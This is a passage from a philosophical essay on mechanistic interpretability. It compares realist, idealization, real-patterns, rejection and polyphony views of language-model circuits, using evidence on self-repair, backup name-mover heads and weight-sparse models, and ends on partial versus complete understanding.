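The weight-sparse models are a challenge to the view that all circuits are idealizations, because their small circuits consist of the model's own neurons and weights and passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency. The view is more plausible for ordinary models. It also conflicts with how Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field. They require the entities in a mechanistic explanation to be real and contrast such explanations with those that rely on idealizations. If permanent idealizations are common, much circuit research falls outside their definition.

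### Real patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett offered a way to avoid choosing between real parts and useful fictions. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data item by item, even if the description makes errors. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule, and some groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. The rule doesn't mention gliders, but someone who knows about them can predict what the grid will do without calculating every cell.

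A circuit could be real in the same way. It would have to compress what the model does and support good predictions, and it wouldn't need sharp boundaries.

Compressing the model's answers is too weak a test, as the Mary-and-John circuits show. Specifying the 1,158 edges of Chen and colleagues' first circuit, out of the 32,500 or so in GPT-2 small, takes about 7,200 bits. Specifying their three-edge circuit takes about 42 bits, and its output still favors the right name 86.7% of the time. If the two names are equally likely to be right, each answer is worth one bit, and the three-edge circuit saves about 0.43 bits per prompt after allowing for its errors. After about 100 prompts, it has saved as many bits as it took to specify. The larger circuit makes no errors on this choice, but it takes about 7,200 prompts to reach the same point.

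The three-edge circuit is an excellent pattern by that measure, but it relies on head 10.7 to favour "Mary", and in the intact model that head works against "Mary". The sentence "choose the name that occurs once" is also very short, and it doesn't mention heads. So to be worth positing, a circuit has to predict both the model's answers and what happens inside the model when someone intervenes.

Self-repair does little to undermine this position, because a pattern can have exceptions. The pattern "something at the last position copies the name that isn't repeated" still holds without the name movers. Having several circuits for one task doesn't undermine the position either. Dennett accepted that two observers could see different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that both could benefit from their predictions.

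Williams and colleagues take a similar view of neural networks. They reject the assumption that a model has one true decomposition, and recommend judging each decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Their example is feature splitting, in which the experimenter's settings determine whether a method finds one broad feature or several narrow ones. They suggest that there may be no single right set of features, though researchers often treat splitting as a sign that the method hasn't found it yet.

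The pattern view could count almost anything as real unless the view's defenders name in advance the predictions a circuit must get right. A circuit would fail if it matched the model on the prompts used to find it but predicted the effects of new interventions no better than a simple rule about the output. If most published circuits failed in this way, the pattern view would offer little support for circuit research.

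This position is closer to realism than it looks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define structure as compressibility, and they accept that the best level of precision depends on what the researcher wants to do. They differ from Dennett mostly in claiming that there is a single correct underlying explanation.

### The case for rejection

A function is multiply realizable if different physical arrangements can carry it out. Self-repair suggests that functions in a language model are like this, and one can turn the point into an argument against explaining models by their causal parts:

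1. Researchers learn what a part does by changing it and seeing what else changes.
2. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, later layers restored about 70% of what a missing middle layer had contributed to the answer. So a model can produce much the same output in more than one way.
3. The effect of removing a part therefore doesn't reveal whether the intact model relied on it.
4. So knowing a model's internal structure gives only a limited ability to predict or control its behaviour.

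Steps 1 to 3 describe a real problem with removing parts one at a time. But researchers can also freeze the components that respond, vary the strength of a signal, or remove several parts together, and these experiments reveal much of what a single ablation misses. Step 4 doesn't follow unless these methods fail too.

Putnam and Fodor argued that creatures with very different brains could share a mental state such as pain, so psychology couldn't reduce to neuroscience. They concluded that psychology needs explanations at its own level, not that pain has no explanation. Likewise, if different attention heads can move a name, the natural conclusion is that moving a name is a better unit of explanation than any particular head.

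Self-repair is also a much more limited case than the ones Putnam and Fodor had in mind. The alternative ways of producing an answer are all contained in one fixed set of weights, so researchers could in principle list them. The length and predictability of that list matter more than the fact that it has several entries.

The evidence on this is mixed. For the name movers, the list seems manageable, because attention to "Mary" in the intact model already identifies most of the known backups. For other types of head, Gong and colleagues' predictions were only slightly better than chance. The case for rejection is therefore weakest for the best-studied example, and it would mostly fail if researchers could predict, for many tasks and before any ablation, which components will compensate and by how much.

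### From a motley mix to polyphony

One can also accept that models reach an answer by many routes and still explain them with circuits. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that form during training and run in parallel, with little central control. Some are general algorithms, and others are shallow shortcuts or memorised text.

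They illustrate this with how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at about 92, and another computes its last digit, 5. Neither pathway gives the answer alone, but combining their results gives 95.

They also cite a 2025 analysis by Merullo and colleagues, which separated weights that matter on many inputs from those that matter on only a few. Removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory but largely preserved logical reasoning. The mix can therefore be separated in at least one way, though only coarsely.

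Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, develop this picture as "polyphony" and distinguish two forms. In compositional polyphony, several pathways have to combine to do the task, as in the addition example. In realisational polyphony, more than one circuit can do the whole task alone. The extreme cases differ in the sign of the interaction term.

They mainly criticize a pattern of reasoning they call the localisation fallacy. Suppose researchers find a reliable circuit that a model uses on some prompts but not on others. The model may use a different reliable circuit on the other prompts, so the first circuit's inactivity doesn't show that the model lacks a reliable method for them. They also warn against assuming that a model reasons badly because it uses a crude shortcut. For example, the estimate "near 92" is crude, but it's part of a procedure that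 gives the exact sum.

In 2025, the two philosophers treated the mixture mainly as a reason for distrust, because a good mechanism could be buried among bad ones. By 2026, their emphasis had changed, and they argued that a coalition that includes crude mechanisms can be reliable and that polyphony can make a model more robust and accurate.

Other mechanisms can still outweigh a reliable one. On tasks that require balancing parentheses, Rai and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying the reliable mechanisms. This is good evidence that these parts are at least separable enough to strengthen on their own.

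On the polyphony view, circuits are therefore still units, but they need not be unique. Queloz and Beckmann say a model understands what it is doing if its output comes from some sound combination of features, connections and circuits, which need not be the same combination each time. Circuits are also only partly independent on this view, since Queloz and Beckmann expect pathways to compensate for one another.

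Their evidence is stronger for compositional polyphony, which the arithmetic examples support well, than for realisational polyphony. For the latter they rely mainly on Chen and colleagues' low-overlap circuits, which may not be complete alternatives, since the model's performance fell to about chance when it lost one of them.

Another of their examples is a highly localised mechanism. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one MLP for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers turn this into 2, for February. The neurons represent the sum on several circles at once. A circle that repeats every 5 numbers can't distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but one that repeats every 20 can. The 28 neurons represent the sum jointly, but they serve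 the rest of the model as a single reusable part.

The view's weakness is that it has no clear rule for counting circuits. Queloz and Beckmann treat the name movers' backups as part of one circuit whose pathways compensate for each other, but they treat Chen and colleagues' circuits as separate, even though those circuits share most of their components. Without such a rule, no experiment could distinguish one circuit with spare pathways from two circuits. If removing one sufficient circuit usually destroyed the behaviour, as it did for the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, that would count against realisational polyphony but not against the compositional form.

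### One unit, two units or a class of heads

The name movers and their backups are a good test of all these positions because researchers have measured them in detail. The three name movers aren't an independent unit, because removing them lowers the model's margin by only about a ninth of what they contribute directly. Adding the eight known backups doesn't make the unit self-contained, since about half of the compensation among attention heads comes from outside both groups.

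| Position | How many units? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realism about heads | At least two kinds | Head 10.2 does more after the loss, while heads 10.1 and 10.10 do the same as before |
| Idealization | One, with corrections | A single name-moving step describes normal behaviour, and links to other heads correct it under damage |
| Real patterns | It depends on the prediction | One step is enough to predict answers, but predicting ablations requires separate heads |
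| Rejection | None | The heads that matter change with the intervention |
| Polyphony | One circuit with several pathways | The pathways compensate for each other |

The eleven heads are not interchangeable. Half of the backups behave differently from name movers in the intact model, so replacing one of these with a name mover would change what the model computes.

The evidence fits a single role that different heads can fill to different degrees. Many more heads can copy names than do so on any one task, and in Pythia the heads in this role changed during training while the algorithm stayed much the same. Because the role is more stable than the heads that fill it, this evidence favours the pattern view, and realism about roles over realism about particular heads.

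But the role isn't a discrete part either, because each name mover also implements many relations unrelated to copying names. No boundary drawn around heads would contain only this role. Smaller units, such as directions in the residual stream or pieces of the weights, might allow a cleaner boundary. If they did, and also predicted the repair, the case for a more literal realism would be much stronger.

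### Partial or complete understanding

The choice between these positions affects what researchers should aim for. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the main study of self-repair in single heads, argues for a pragmatic approach in which researchers work on real models, judge progress by empirical feedback, and accept partial understanding. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the more ambitious long-term goal of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, betting that deeper understanding will carry over better when models change.

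Redundancy makes the ambitious aim harder to meet. In an OR gate, each branch is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a circuit that passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity has to contain both branches. Gao and colleagues' circuits passed both tests, but in small models that took a lot of compute to train to have simple parts. A participant in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* objects that research fails to explain much of models' performance, and takes this as a sign that the ambitious aim is far from being met. This objection is weaker against the pragmatic aim, which doesn't require explaining most of a model's performance.

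For a pragmatist, self-repair matters when it interferes with attempts to change a model's behaviour. Kamath and colleagues suspected self-repair when they had to alter many heads to stop a model from repeating "Sally". But Merullo and colleagues almost doubled GPT-2 medium's accuracy on the colour task by changing only four heads. They did this without a complete account of the model, though they needed to know the right answers.

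Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Researchers explained the error by finding neurons that respond both to pictures of things and to their written names. That discovery concerned a small part of the model, so the example is at least as good an argument for partial understanding. Kästner and Crook themselves accept that a useful explanation needn't cover every parameter.

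Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that how complete an explanation has to be depends partly on its use. A rough account may be enough to steer or monitor a model, but a guarantee about its behaviour requires much more precision. To make a model answer differently, a researcher can try an intervention, see whether it works, and ignore any backup that stays inactive. Guaranteeing that the model can't do something requires finding every backup, because a single one left out of the circuit could restore the behaviour.
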